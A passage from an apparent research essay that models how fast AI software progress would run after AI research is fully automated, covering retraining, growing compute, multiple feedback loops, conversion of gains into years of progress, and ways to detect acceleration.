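Retraining partly offsets these corrections. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separately models the delay before an improvement in AI's capabilities raises research productivity, but Davidson and Houlden's estimate of f already includes this delay. Their retraining variant covers how the length of training runs changes afterwards.

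They assume that whenever the pace of progress doubles, training runs must be half as long to keep up, which uses up efficiency gains that would otherwise make models more capable.

When progress slows, the same process works in reverse. Suppose a training run takes three months at the baseline pace. At 8 times that pace, it would have to take about 11 days. As the pace falls to 4 times, 2 times and then the baseline, the company can lengthen its runs to three weeks, six weeks and three months. Each doubling in length lets it put twice as much computation into a model with the same chips. The model therefore improves more than the new algorithms alone would allow, and the automated researchers become more productive.

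In the formula, if software previously doubled N times before the pace halved or doubled, it now doubles N + 1 times. The exponent δ, which determines how much longer each doubling takes, becomes:

δ / (1 + |δ|)

The absolute value makes the change work in both directions. For δ = 0.2, the new exponent is 1/6, which gives the six doublings per halving mentioned earlier, or 18 doublings in total instead of 15.

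The effect may be larger than this. To halve the length of a training run, a company must double its training efficiency. That counts as two doublings in the example's unit, but the variant includes only one. Including both would raise the original total from 15 doublings to 21.

If f = 4 and the limit is 40 doublings away, the published retraining rule raises the total from 8 doublings to almost 10 and extends the burst from 11 months to about 14. The rule makes less difference in the first year, when software doubles about 9 times instead of 8.3.

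## Adding computing power that keeps growing

The analysis so far holds computing power fixed from the moment of full automation, which is why the pace of progress keeps falling. But a company that has just automated its research is unlikely to stop buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. More chips let the company run more automated researchers, train better ones and do more experiments. If this growth continues, the pace settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero. The steady speedup is this level divided by the baseline pace.

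### The steady pace before and after automation

The equation of motion gives the growth rate of software, g, as a product of powers of labour, experiment compute and existing software. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how fast g itself changes, in percentage terms:

rate of change of g = p · gL + q · gC − β · g

Here gL is the growth rate of research labour and gC is the growth rate of computing power. The exponent on experiment compute is q = λ(1 − α), just as p is the exponent on labour, and it is also 0.3 in the example. Growing inputs raise the pace, while the last term lowers it because improvements become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same relation using a single measure of research effort instead of the two inputs.

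Before automation, labour grows only as fast as companies hire. The pace is steady when the terms cancel out:

steady pace before = (p · gL + q · gC) / β

After automation, labour grows with both software and computing power. Suppose it doubles γ times when computing power doubles and software stays the same. Labour then grows at a rate of γ · gC + g, and collecting the terms with g gives:

steady pace after = (p · γ · gC + q · gC) / (β − p)

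Since β − p equals β(1 − r), the ratio of the two is:

steady speedup = (α · γ · gC + (1 − α) · gC) / (α · gL + (1 − α) · gC) × 1/(1 − r)

The fraction before the multiplication sign compares how fast inputs from outside the feedback loop grow after automation with how fast they grew before. It equals 1 if chips now add labour as fast as hiring did. The steady speedup in the example is then 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, so software doubles about every 36 days instead of every 3 months.

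The factor 1/(1 − r) arises because better software adds labour, which improves software further. At r = 0.6, when extra chips bring one additional doubling of software, labour doubles too, which eventually brings another 0.6 doublings. Those bring 0.36 more, then 0.22, and so on, for a total of 2.5. The multiplier is 2 at r = 0.5, 3.3 at 0.7 and 5 at 0.8. At r = 1 the series has no finite sum, so there is no steady pace and progress keeps accelerating for as long as computing power grows.

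Economists have found a similar effect in whole economies. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) shows that technology grows permanently faster if research comes to depend more on capital and the contribution of scientists doesn't shrink too much in return. Population growth limits the number of scientists, whereas a faster-growing economy can also invest more in capital. The growth of capital is part of the result in that model, but here we take the growth of computing power as given for now.

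### Estimates of the steady speedup

Davidson's speed-up calculator uses the same quantities. The user enters gL, gC, γ, α and r (labeled r_cog), and the calculator assumes that computing power for training and running AI systems keeps growing at a constant rate. Davidson describes γ as the effect of training compute on each researcher's productivity. But he also gives the new growth rate of the research workforce as γ × gC, so γ must also account for the growing number of copies.

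His quick best guesses give a 3.3-fold speedup in software progress. If software and computing power each account for half of AI progress, AI progress as a whole becomes about 2.1 times as fast. With r = 0.6, a 3.3-fold speedup would require outside inputs to contribute about a third more growth than before automation.

The example's steady speedup of 2.5 is plausible, and even cautious, if computing power keeps growing as it has. Cunningham and colleagues report that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, more slowly than chips. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and chips 3.3-fold, the steady speedup is 2.8 when γ is 1, meaning that twice the chips run twice as many automated researchers. If the company also uses the chips to train better researchers and γ is 2, the speedup is 4.2. Greenblatt would probably estimate a higher speedup, because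 he thinks that tripling a company's staff is worth only about as much as doubling it with equally able people who need no time to settle in.

Companies can also shift chips from other uses to automated researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Such growth adds to the initial jump, not to the steady speedup, because a share can't exceed 100%.

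Davidson had earlier made two estimates in comments on Greenblatt's post about progress without an explosion. He assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, that labour and computing power used to grow at the same rate, and that labour grows twice as fast after automation. The inputs then contribute 1.5 times as much growth as before. With a multiplier of 3, software progress becomes 4.5 times as fast and overall AI progress slightly less than 3 times as fast. With a multiplier of 2, software progress becomes 3 times as fast and overall progress 2 times as fast. In those comments, r measured the combined returns to labour and experiments, so he wrote the multiplier as 1/(1 − α·r). Here, r means only labour's share of those returns, α·r, so his multipliers of 3 and 2 correspond to r values of 0.67 and 0.5.

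### Does experiment compute feed the loop?

In the same discussion, Davidson wondered whether he was right to apply the multiplier to experiments. Better software creates more automated researchers, but it doesn't create more chips to test their ideas on, so experiments never become part of a closed loop.

The derivation shows that Davidson's formula was right. Both inputs, labour and experiments, appear in the numerator of the steady pace and are divided by the same denominator, β − p. An improvement found through extra experiments creates as many new automated researchers as one found through extra labour, so the loop amplifies both equally. Only labour's exponent, p, reduces the denominator, so a large weight on experiments raises the contribution of growing computing power without increasing the multiplier.

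Experiments would be part of the loop if better software reduced the computing power each one needs, as Davidson has argued elsewhere. But better software already had this effect when people did the research, so an r estimated from past progress should include it. Adding it separately would count it twice.

### From the initial jump to the steady pace

If m is the steady speedup, the steady pace is m · g₀, and the rule for how g changes becomes:

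rate of change of g = δ · (m · g₀ − g)

The pace falls when it is above the steady level and rises when it is below. The solution is easiest to read in terms of the doubling time, T:

T(t) = T_end − (T_end − T_start) · e^(−δ · m · g₀ · t)

In the example, the doubling time starts at 11 days and approaches 36 days, closing half of the remaining gap every six months. With constant compute, the doubling time would keep growing by the same amount each month forever. The pace of progress falls from 8 times the baseline to 3.8 times after six months, 3.0 after one year and 2.6 after two years. Most of the initial jump is gone within a year, but progress remains much faster than before automation.

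Software doubles 17 times in the first year, compared with 12 when computing power is constant. In the second year it doubles 11 times, compared with just over 4.

Since the pace never returns to the baseline, the total gain no longer has an end point. What remains finite is the one-off gain, the factor by which software ends up ahead of where it would be if it had grown at the steady pace from the start. Integrating the difference between the two paces gives:

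one-off gain = (f/m)^(1/δ)

This is the earlier formula for the total gain with f replaced by f/m. In the example it is 3.2^5, or about 340-fold (2.5 OOMs). If earlier AI systems have already used up some of the easier improvements and f is only 4, the one-off gain shrinks to 1.6^5, or about tenfold. The burst is then small, but progress remains permanently faster.

There is no burst if the initial speedup, f, is below the steady speedup, m. With f = 2 and m = 2.5, the pace climbs slowly from 2 to about 2.35 times the baseline in the first year. A larger initial speedup can also produce a gradual rise if r is close to the threshold of 1. At r = 0.8 and f = 4, the pace rises from 4 towards 5 times the baseline. Progress speeds up in these cases even though r is below 1, because the growing supply of chips initially adds to the pace faster than diminishing returns reduce it.

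### If computing power grows more slowly

Greenblatt warns that computing power may be growing much more slowly than today by the time AI research is fully automated. Vladimir Nesov, who doubts that fast-thinking AI systems would learn fast, expects most of any current speedup to disappear once companies stop scaling up so quickly, because researchers will have used up the easy improvements that larger experiments made possible.

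Cunningham and colleagues list several reasons why growth might slow, including shortages of power and capital and limits on what the economy can pay for. Another is local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

The next table, a new calculation with r = 0.6 and p = 0.3, shows the effect. Paces are multiples of the old baseline.

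| Initial speedup (f) | Growth of computing power | Steady speedup | Pace after one year | Pace after two years | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | 1.5 | 0.8 | 12.2 |
| 8 | Half the old rate | 1.25 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| **8** | **Unchanged** | **2.5** | **3.0** | **2.6** | **17.0** |
| 4 | None | None | 1.2 | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| 4 | Half the old rate | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 10.4 |
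| 4 | Unchanged | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 12.7 |

Halving the growth of computing power halves the steady speedup but reduces first-year progress by less than three doublings. Research by people would also have slowed, eventually to half the old baseline if hiring slowed too, so progress with automation is still 2.5 times as fast as it would have been without it. Greenblatt also says that the acceleration would be relative to a lower baseline.

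Growing computing power might matter more than the table suggests if new algorithms only work well at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms can be no better than the available training compute allows. Automated researchers could then discover a great deal in the first year without making AI much more capable, and the benefits would arrive only as the company added chips. If its training compute grew 3.3-fold a year, a company would need almost six years before it could use algorithms that required 1,000 times its current amount. But researchers may have found mostly large-scale algorithms because they expected computing power to keep growing. In that case, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could look for ones that work well at smaller scale.

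The steady pace also falls as software approaches its limits. As r falls, the multiplier shrinks and each additional chip contributes less. By the time r has dropped from 0.6 to 0.375, the steady pace equals the old baseline. With f = 4, computing power growing as fast as before and a limit 40 doublings away, software doubles about 11 times in the first year. The pace returns to the baseline after about 18 doublings and 28 months, compared with 8 doublings and 11 months if computing power is constant.

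### Was the old pace sustainable?

All these ratios assume that the baseline pace was steady, which doesn't fit the example well. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and chips 3.3-fold, an r of 0.6 implies that human researchers could sustain only about 1.8 doublings of software a year, but the example assumes four. To sustain four, staff and chips would each have had to grow about tenfold a year. The mismatch would be larger under a recent estimate, used by Chan and colleagues, that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Each of those doublings counts as two in the example's unit, so software would double about 5.3 times a year instead of four.

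The measured growth rates would fit an r of about 1.3, but at that value automation would cause an explosion instead of a temporary speedup. If r is 0.6, either software has improved more slowly than estimated, or research inputs have grown faster than staff and chip numbers indicate, or software progress was about to slow down anyway. In the last case, the steady pace after automation would be about 5 doublings a year when γ is 1, which is 2.8 times what people could have sustained but only 1.3 times the baseline. We therefore treat 2.5 as the result for a steady baseline, and 1.3 as a reasonable lower value even if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate.

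### When several weak loops add up

Automated researchers could also speed up the growth of computing power. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Estimate of r | Chance of acceleration |
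|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About 1.2 | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | About 4, before allowing for physical limits | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chip factories, using robots | Above 1 | 80% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts from an r of 5 for all the inputs to hardware research. It reduces this to 3 because cognitive work is only part of those inputs, doubles it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and lowers it to 4 because the easier improvements will be gone. It expects a further reduction because current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits, but gives no figure. For chip production, Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in robot technology raises r above 1 unless scarce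 materials offset it. These estimates are rough, and Forethought presents the whole piece as a research note in which it has limited confidence.

Forethought adds up the r values of several loops to find out whether they would accelerate together. Suppose the software loop has an r of 0.6 and the chip technology loop an r of 0.5, so that each would slow down by itself. If research labour doubles, software eventually doubles 0.6 times and chip performance 0.5 times. The number of automated researchers depends on the product of the two, so it doubles 1.1 times. This is more than the one doubling that started the process, so the two loops accelerate together.

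A second loop also matters if the sum of the r values stays below 1. In the example, adding a chip technology loop with an r of 0.2 raises the multiplier from 2.5 to 5. Simple addition understates the effect, because better chips also allow more experiments, which makes experiment compute part of the loop. With this included, a chip technology loop with an r of 0.25 would be enough to reach the threshold in the example, rather than the 0.4 needed according to simple addition.

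Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. The three estimates are not independent. For example, if greater intelligence does little for research, all three loops are weak.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general theory. Its model links several research sectors, so that progress in one raises productivity in others, and adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if automation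 spreads to further tasks fast enough. As with the total gains near the threshold, the result is infinite because the equations have no ceiling, but the simulation does show that the software loop might need only a little help from other sectors.

The economic loop can also work within a single company. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more revenue pays for 1% more new chips. If these chips go only to experiments and automated researchers, the combined loop in the example meets their condition for acceleration when each 1% improvement in software raises revenue by more than a third of 1%.

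For comparison, they report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. With four doublings of software a year, that is 0.4 doublings of revenue per doubling of software, slightly above the threshold. But some of the revenue growth came from larger models and wider adoption, so better software alone probably raises revenue by less. Companies have also funded most of their spending with investors' money, which depends on expectations as much as on revenue.

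Even if the total r is above 1, progress could slow down after full automation and accelerate again only some years later, once AI-designed chips and data centres paid for by AI revenue arrive in large numbers. In the example, most of the initial jump fades within a year, whereas new chips take time to design, manufacture and install. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

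## Converting the gain into years of AI progress

A number of doublings gives little idea of how much better the resulting AI systems would be, so Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper converts software gains into years of AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. The example looks much less dramatic by this measure than its 32,768-fold improvement suggests, because it produces roughly a year and a half of AI progress in the first year.

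### From doublings to years

The first step is to divide the number of doublings by the number that the baseline pace would have produced in a year. In the example, software doubles 12.2 times in the first year after full automation, and the baseline is four doublings a year:

12.2 / 4 = 3.05 years of software progress

But recent AI progress also came from growing computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of it, so a year of software progress counts as half a year of AI progress:

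3.05 × 0.5 = 1.5 years of AI progress

The unit used to measure software progress doesn't affect the result, provided the gain and the baseline rate use the same one. Measured in training efficiency, the example's gain is 6.1 doublings and the baseline is two doublings a year, which again gives 3.05 years.

This calculation holds computing power constant, so software must improve at twice its baseline pace just for AI to progress as fast as it did before. In the example, software's pace falls below that level after about eight months, when AI is about seven months ahead of the old trend. By the end of the burst, after 19 months, the lead has shrunk to less than four months. With the corrections for earlier automation and for the limits of software, the first year brings 8.3 doublings, or 1.04 years of AI progress.

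If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, it contributes its usual half year of AI progress and also speeds up software research. The 17 doublings of software in the first year are worth another 2.1 years, for a total of 2.6 years. With both corrections, the total is about 1.9 years.

The next table shows how the first-year result for the uncorrected example changes with software's share of recent progress.

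| Software's share of recent AI progress | Years of AI progress, constant computing power | Years of AI progress, computing power growing as before |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| **50%** | **1.5** | **2.6** |
| 70% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

An equal split is a reasonable assumption, though nobody has measured it precisely. Davidson and Houlden's own figures, with effective compute growing tenfold a year and training efficiency fourfold, imply that software accounts for 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Erdil and Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), estimate that software efficiency and the computing power for experiments have both grown three- to fourfold a year. That fits an equal split if computing power for training grew at a similar rate.

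### Which bursts bring three years of progress in one

Three years of AI progress within a year has become a common benchmark because Davidson and Houlden use it for their main result. With constant computing power, reaching it requires six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. At the threshold of r = 1, the pace never drops, so an initial speedup of f = 6 is just enough. Below the threshold, f has to be higher because the pace slows over time.

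The next table gives the years of AI progress in the first year for different values of f and r. It uses the smooth formula with p = 0.3, an equal split between software and computing power, and no limit on software. Figures of three years or more are in bold.

| Initial speedup (f) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
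| 8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.99 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | **3.5** | **4.9** |
| 32 | 2.0 | 2.6 | **3.5** | **4.9** | **7.4** |

For the gain to reach three years of AI progress, r must be slightly above 0.9 with an 8-fold initial speedup, at least 0.74 with a 16-fold speedup, and at least 0.65 with a 32-fold speedup. A 2-fold initial speedup never brings a full year, because it only just replaces the missing growth in computing power and then fades.

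If f, r and p follow Davidson and Houlden's ranges, with r between 0.4 and 1, we estimate that a temporary speedup would produce three years of progress in one year in about one case in six. Limits on how far software can improve make this less likely. For f = 32 and r = 0.7, a limit 73 doublings away, the middle of their range, lowers the first-year result from 3.5 to 2.8 years, and a limit 40 doublings away lowers it to 2.4. Three years of progress in one year is therefore possible below the threshold, but it requires a large initial speedup, an r not far below 1 and plenty of room for software to improve.

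Growing computing power lowers the initial speedup needed. If chips alone supply half a year of progress, software needs only 20 doublings. With r = 0.6 and the steady speedup of 2.5 from the previous section, an initial speedup of 12.5 is enough, compared with 15 in the simple model and 8 in the example.

### Comparing the published estimates

Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year and an 18% chance of at least ten. These figures cover all values of r, including those above 1, and count any twelve-month period in a simulated run. If progress accelerates, its fastest year may come long after full automation, whereas a temporary speedup is fastest in its first year.

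Cases with r below 1 therefore contribute little to the 57%. They make up 42% of the simulated cases, but if about one in six reaches three years, they account for only roughly 7 of the 57 percentage points. They contribute almost nothing to the 18%, because ten years of AI progress requires 80 doublings in a year, which would take a 20-fold initial speedup even if the pace never dropped. The headline figures are therefore much too high for anyone who is confident that r is below 1.

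AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, comes closer to the case in question. It focuses on research taste, meaning how well AI systems choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's model, it can also include growing computing power. Its simulated runs range from a takeoff within months to an explosion that fizzles out, after which reaching superintelligence requires more computing power.

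Greenblatt looked at a run that barely misses an explosion. In the year after full automation, AI advances by slightly more than two years of progress. It goes from automating AI research to at least matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in a little less than a year. He suspects the model behind this run somewhat underestimates the jump, because it leaves out the speed and number of AI systems outside coding. His rough calculation with Davidson and Houlden's model gives about 2.5 years of progress.

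In the same run, the acceleration of software research due to AI rises from 24-fold to 270-fold. This acceleration can rise even as progress slows, because Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing a company that uses AI with one at the same stage that does not. As software improves, the remaining problems get harder, so a company without AI would progress more and more slowly. In our example, the acceleration measured this way rises from 8-fold to about 100-fold during the first year, while the actual pace drops from 8 to 1.5 times the baseline.

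For the same reason, the figure of 24 is not the initial speedup, f. If software progress had started at 24 times its old pace and barely slowed, the first year would have brought about twelve years of AI progress. In their April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned an acceleration of 25 to a superhuman AI researcher and 250 to a superintelligent one, with about four months between the two. They have since replaced that forecast with the AI Futures Model.

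Greenblatt's overall forecast is higher. In a 2025 comment, he gave a median of six OOMs of effective compute in the first year after full automation, or about five years of progress at the current rate. He was very uncertain, with a 25th percentile of 2.5 OOMs (two years) and a 75th percentile of 12 OOMs (ten years). The forecast assumes full automation happens in about 2029, computing power grows 3.5-fold during the year, and the company goes as fast as possible. He expected software research to start at about 15 times the human pace and to get faster before it slowed, which means an r above 1 at first. So his median doesn't describe a temporary speedup, although the lower part of his range includes such cases.

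The lowest estimate comes from Erdil and Barnett. They get a limit of one order of magnitude on a software explosion by applying Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for US manufacturing, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, to AI research. They know of no good estimate for AI research itself and accept that its elasticity might be 1 or higher, which would remove the limit. Later discussions often leave out these caveats. Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated parts of research without speeding up science dramatically. That is weak evidence about full automation, since people still do the remaining work.

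A tenfold gain in training efficiency equals about 0.8 years of AI progress. The earlier capped model, with the same elasticity, gives almost the same figure for the first year. If Erdil and Barnett's comparison with manufacturing holds, a year of fully automated research on fixed hardware would therefore improve AI slightly less than an ordinary year does now. This fits their expectation that progress will come mainly from more computing power.

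| Estimate | Result | Assumption about r | Computing power | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 57% chance of at least 3 years in one, 18% chance of at least 10 | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Constant | Full automation, f from 2 to 32 |
| Run of the AI Futures Project's model | Slightly more than 2 years in the first year | Feedback loop just too weak to explode | Model allows growth | Full automation, research 24 times as fast as without AI |
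| Greenblatt's 2025 comment | Median of 5 years in the first year | Above 1 at first | Grows 3.5-fold | Full automation in about 2029, research about 15 times as fast |
| Erdil and Barnett (Epoch AI) | Less than one OOM, or about 0.8 years in total | None given; experiments cap the pace | Constant | Full automation, no initial speedup given |
| The example | 1.5 years in the first year | 0.6 | Constant | Full automation, f = 8 |
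| The example with both corrections | 1.0 years in the first year | 0.6, falling towards the limits | Constant | Full automation, f = 4 |

Most of the spread in the table comes from different assumptions about r and computing power. If the feedback loop is clearly too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, a reasonable range is one to three years of AI progress in the first year, with the low end for constant computing power and the high end for computing power that keeps growing. If experiments limit research as severely as Erdil and Barnett suggest, the result could fall below this range.

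### What the gain would buy

Davidson and Houlden compare the gain with the progress between past models. It took three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The first year in the example would bring half as much progress as one of those three-year periods. But it would start from systems that already match top human experts in every part of AI research, so even that much progress could produce AI that is better than any person at much of this work.

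Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a more detailed conversion. Once AI systems match top experts, he estimates that each OOM of effective compute could buy all of the following at once:

- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the thinking speed
- An increase in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession

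A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's abilities vary. If abilities follow a normal distribution, someone 1 SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone 2 SDs above it is better than 98%. In a profession of two million people, the best person is almost 5 SDs above the median.

Greenblatt guesses that a company that has just automated its research could run 20,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. The table applies his conversion to this starting point. The example's 12.2 doublings correspond to about 1.8 OOMs of effective compute. At his rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, three years of AI progress is 3.6 OOMs.

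| | The example, first year | Three years of AI progress | Greenblatt's median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in effective compute | 1.8 OOMs | 3.6 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
| Copies running in parallel | 150,000 | 1 million | 15 million |
| Thinking speed relative to people | 75 times | 110 times | 190 times |
| Ability above the best human AI researcher | 1.7 SDs | 3.8 SDs | 6.7 SDs |

For the million-fold gain in the last column, Greenblatt rounds the result up to 20 million copies at 200 times human speed. Together, the copies would do as much work as four billion people who were each far better at it than any human expert. Davidson and Houlden count the same gain as six years of AI progress rather than Greenblatt's five, because they assume that effective compute grows tenfold a year instead of about fifteenfold.

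Even the first column describes a large change. The number of AI researchers grows more than sevenfold, and each goes from slightly worse than the best human to clearly better. We would have to search thousands of Earths, each with two million AI researchers, to find a person that good.

Greenblatt's figure for ability is the least certain part of the conversion. He bases it partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about 1 SD higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. The gap ranged from 0.5 SDs on the SAT to 1.9 on a calculus exam. The reasoning model o3 was also about 1 SD better than o1 at competitive programming, with about ten times as much compute. Other comparisons suggest larger gains. AlphaGo Zero's training in the board game Go suggests 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, and the relationship between brain size and IQ in people suggests 2 to 6.

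Greenblatt also considers a simpler rule, in which each OOM moves an AI system up 20-fold in the ranking of a profession. Under this rule, the example would end with AI researchers as good as the best person from about 25 Earths. He thinks the rule may be more accurate near the top of the human range but too pessimistic far above it. The example stays fairly close to that range, so its systems might be only modestly better than the best people.

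### If effective compute buys less than it used to

All these conversions assume that a given increase in effective compute will improve AI as much as it has in the past. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this may be too optimistic. Developers may have to use a lot of compute to produce high-quality training data, which earlier models didn't require. The assumption could also be too pessimistic if researchers find designs that make better use of additional compute.

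Some researchers already see weak returns. One sceptic argues that GPT-4.5 was not much better than GPT-4 despite using ten times as much computing power, and attributes much of the recent progress to one-off gains, such as training models to reason at length before answering. If that is right, these gains have temporarily raised the recent rate of progress, and software gains after full automation would deliver less than the estimate in years suggests.

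Davidson has checked part of the assumption. In his model, ten times as much effective training compute makes AI researchers good enough to make research four times as fast. When he combined Greenblatt's conversion with a survey about the value of top researchers, he got a factor of only 2.2. He concluded that he may have given too much weight to improvements in ability, although the lower figure seemed implausible to him in other ways. With 2.2 instead of 4, the evidence behind the example's r of 0.6 would imply an r of about 0.34. The first year would then bring about 1.2 years of AI progress instead of 1.5. The difference is fairly small because the baseline also contains fewer doublings.

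Greater ability might also be worth less in some fields than in others. Greenblatt expects the returns to remain high for a while in AI research, where the best people achieve much more than the typical researcher at a leading company. But a gain of several SDs beyond the best human is outside the range we can observe in people, and he thinks the returns could diminish sharply not far above that range.

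He suggests another method that does not rely on effective compute. Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best. If progress ran at the old pace during that time, another 1.5 years of such progress would take AI three-quarters of that distance beyond the best researcher. If AI was already speeding up research, those two years might contain three years of ordinary progress, and the additional 1.5 years would cover only half the distance. Nobody can apply this method yet because it needs data from the period just before full automation. It could eventually replace most of the guesswork in these conversions, as long as AI improves in roughly the same way above the human range as within it.

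## Telling a fading speedup from an accelerating one

An observer can tell whether r is above or below 1 by timing successive doublings of software. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1. The difference is small at first, though, and other changes at an AI company can look like acceleration or hide it. Data from 2026 suggest that progress has sped up, but they don't show what r is.

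### The doubling-time test

To apply the test, an observer has to separate the effects of better software from those of more computing power. Every few weeks, researchers inside a company could use their latest methods to train a model to the same level of performance and record how much computing power it takes. Each halving of that amount is about two doublings of software in the example's unit. Outsiders rarely know how much computing power went into a model, so they have to use benchmark scores, which also rise when a company buys more chips.

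If computing power is constant, each doubling takes 2^δ times as long as the one before, where δ = p(1/r − 1). An observer who has measured δ can solve for r:

r = p / (p + δ)

Suppose each doubling takes 5% longer than the last. Then r is about 0.67 if p is 0.15, 0.8 if p is 0.3, and 0.89 if p is 0.6. But the sign of δ shows whether r is above or below 1, whatever the value of p.

The test becomes harder if the company keeps adding chips, because they also run more experiments and more automated researchers. Rearranging the equation for growing computing power gives:

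δ = ((p · γ + q) · gC − rate of change of g) / g

As before, g is the growth rate of software, gC is the growth rate of computing power, q is the exponent on experiment compute, and γ is the number of times labour doubles when computing power doubles. If p and q are both 0.3 and γ is 1, 3.3-fold yearly growth in computing power would alone double the pace of software progress within a year. The observer has to subtract this effect, so even the sign of δ now depends on estimates of p and q.

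### How long the test takes

The next table is a new calculation that assumes p = 0.3, an 8-fold initial speedup and constant computing power. The last two columns show how many doublings an observer must time before the trend is twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance. They assume that each measured doubling time has an independent error of 20% or 50%.

| r | Change in doubling time per doubling | Eleventh doubling compared with the first | Time for ten doublings | Doublings needed with 20% errors | Doublings needed with 50% errors |
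|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | +15% | 4 times as long | 7.6 months | 5 (2.5 months) | 9 (6.3 months) |
| 0.8 | +5% | 1.7 times as long | 4.8 months | 9 (4.2 months) | 17 (10 months) |
| 1.2 | −3% | 0.7 times as long | 3.2 months | 12 (3.7 months) | 22 (5.9 months) |

After ten doublings, the difference between an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 is clear. But by then software has improved 1,000-fold, and only three to five months have passed since full automation. An r of 0.6 is easier to recognise, because progress fades about three times as fast as at 0.8.

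Errors of 20% are probably optimistic, because the first doubling takes only 11 days and even a fast-moving company finishes new models much less often. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At an 8-fold pace, several doublings would pass between such models, so nobody could time each doubling from model scores.

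Results from so few models also depend heavily on how the analyst divides them. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated how much faster its models' scores were rising than before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two versions of that estimate. If the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Starting the period one model later, with Opus 4.6, raises that factor to 4.28. The second estimate is 2.3 times the first, a larger difference than the whole change in doubling time over ten doublings at r = 0.8.

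### What can imitate or hide acceleration

A new jump in automation is the easiest change to mistake for acceleration. If a company suddenly doubles its research labour, for example by moving chips to its automated researchers, the pace rises by 23% when p is 0.3. Each extra doubling of labour cancels out r/(1 − r) doublings' worth of fading, which is four at r = 0.8 but only one and a half at r = 0.6. The pace then starts to fall again, whereas true acceleration continues without further jumps. An observer should therefore start timing doublings only after the last such jump. This is hardly possible before full automation, because AI systems keep taking over more of the work.

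Growing computing power can make a fade harder to detect for longer, because a pace of progress that starts below its steady level keeps rising towards it. With r = 0.8 and computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, that level is about 3.4 times the baseline.

Combining figures from several companies can have a similar effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased, without either company having to grow faster than before. The same can happen in an index of the best available models when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

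Benchmarks with a ceiling cause the opposite error, making steady progress look as if it is fading. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, further improvements no longer raise their scores. Adding harder tasks fixes this, but it can also change the measured trend.

Real acceleration might also level off while r is still above 1. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any particular date. It can become infinite at a particular date only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new generation of AI researchers took at least a few weeks to train, that alone might stop doubling times from shrinking.

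### Capability indices and time horizons

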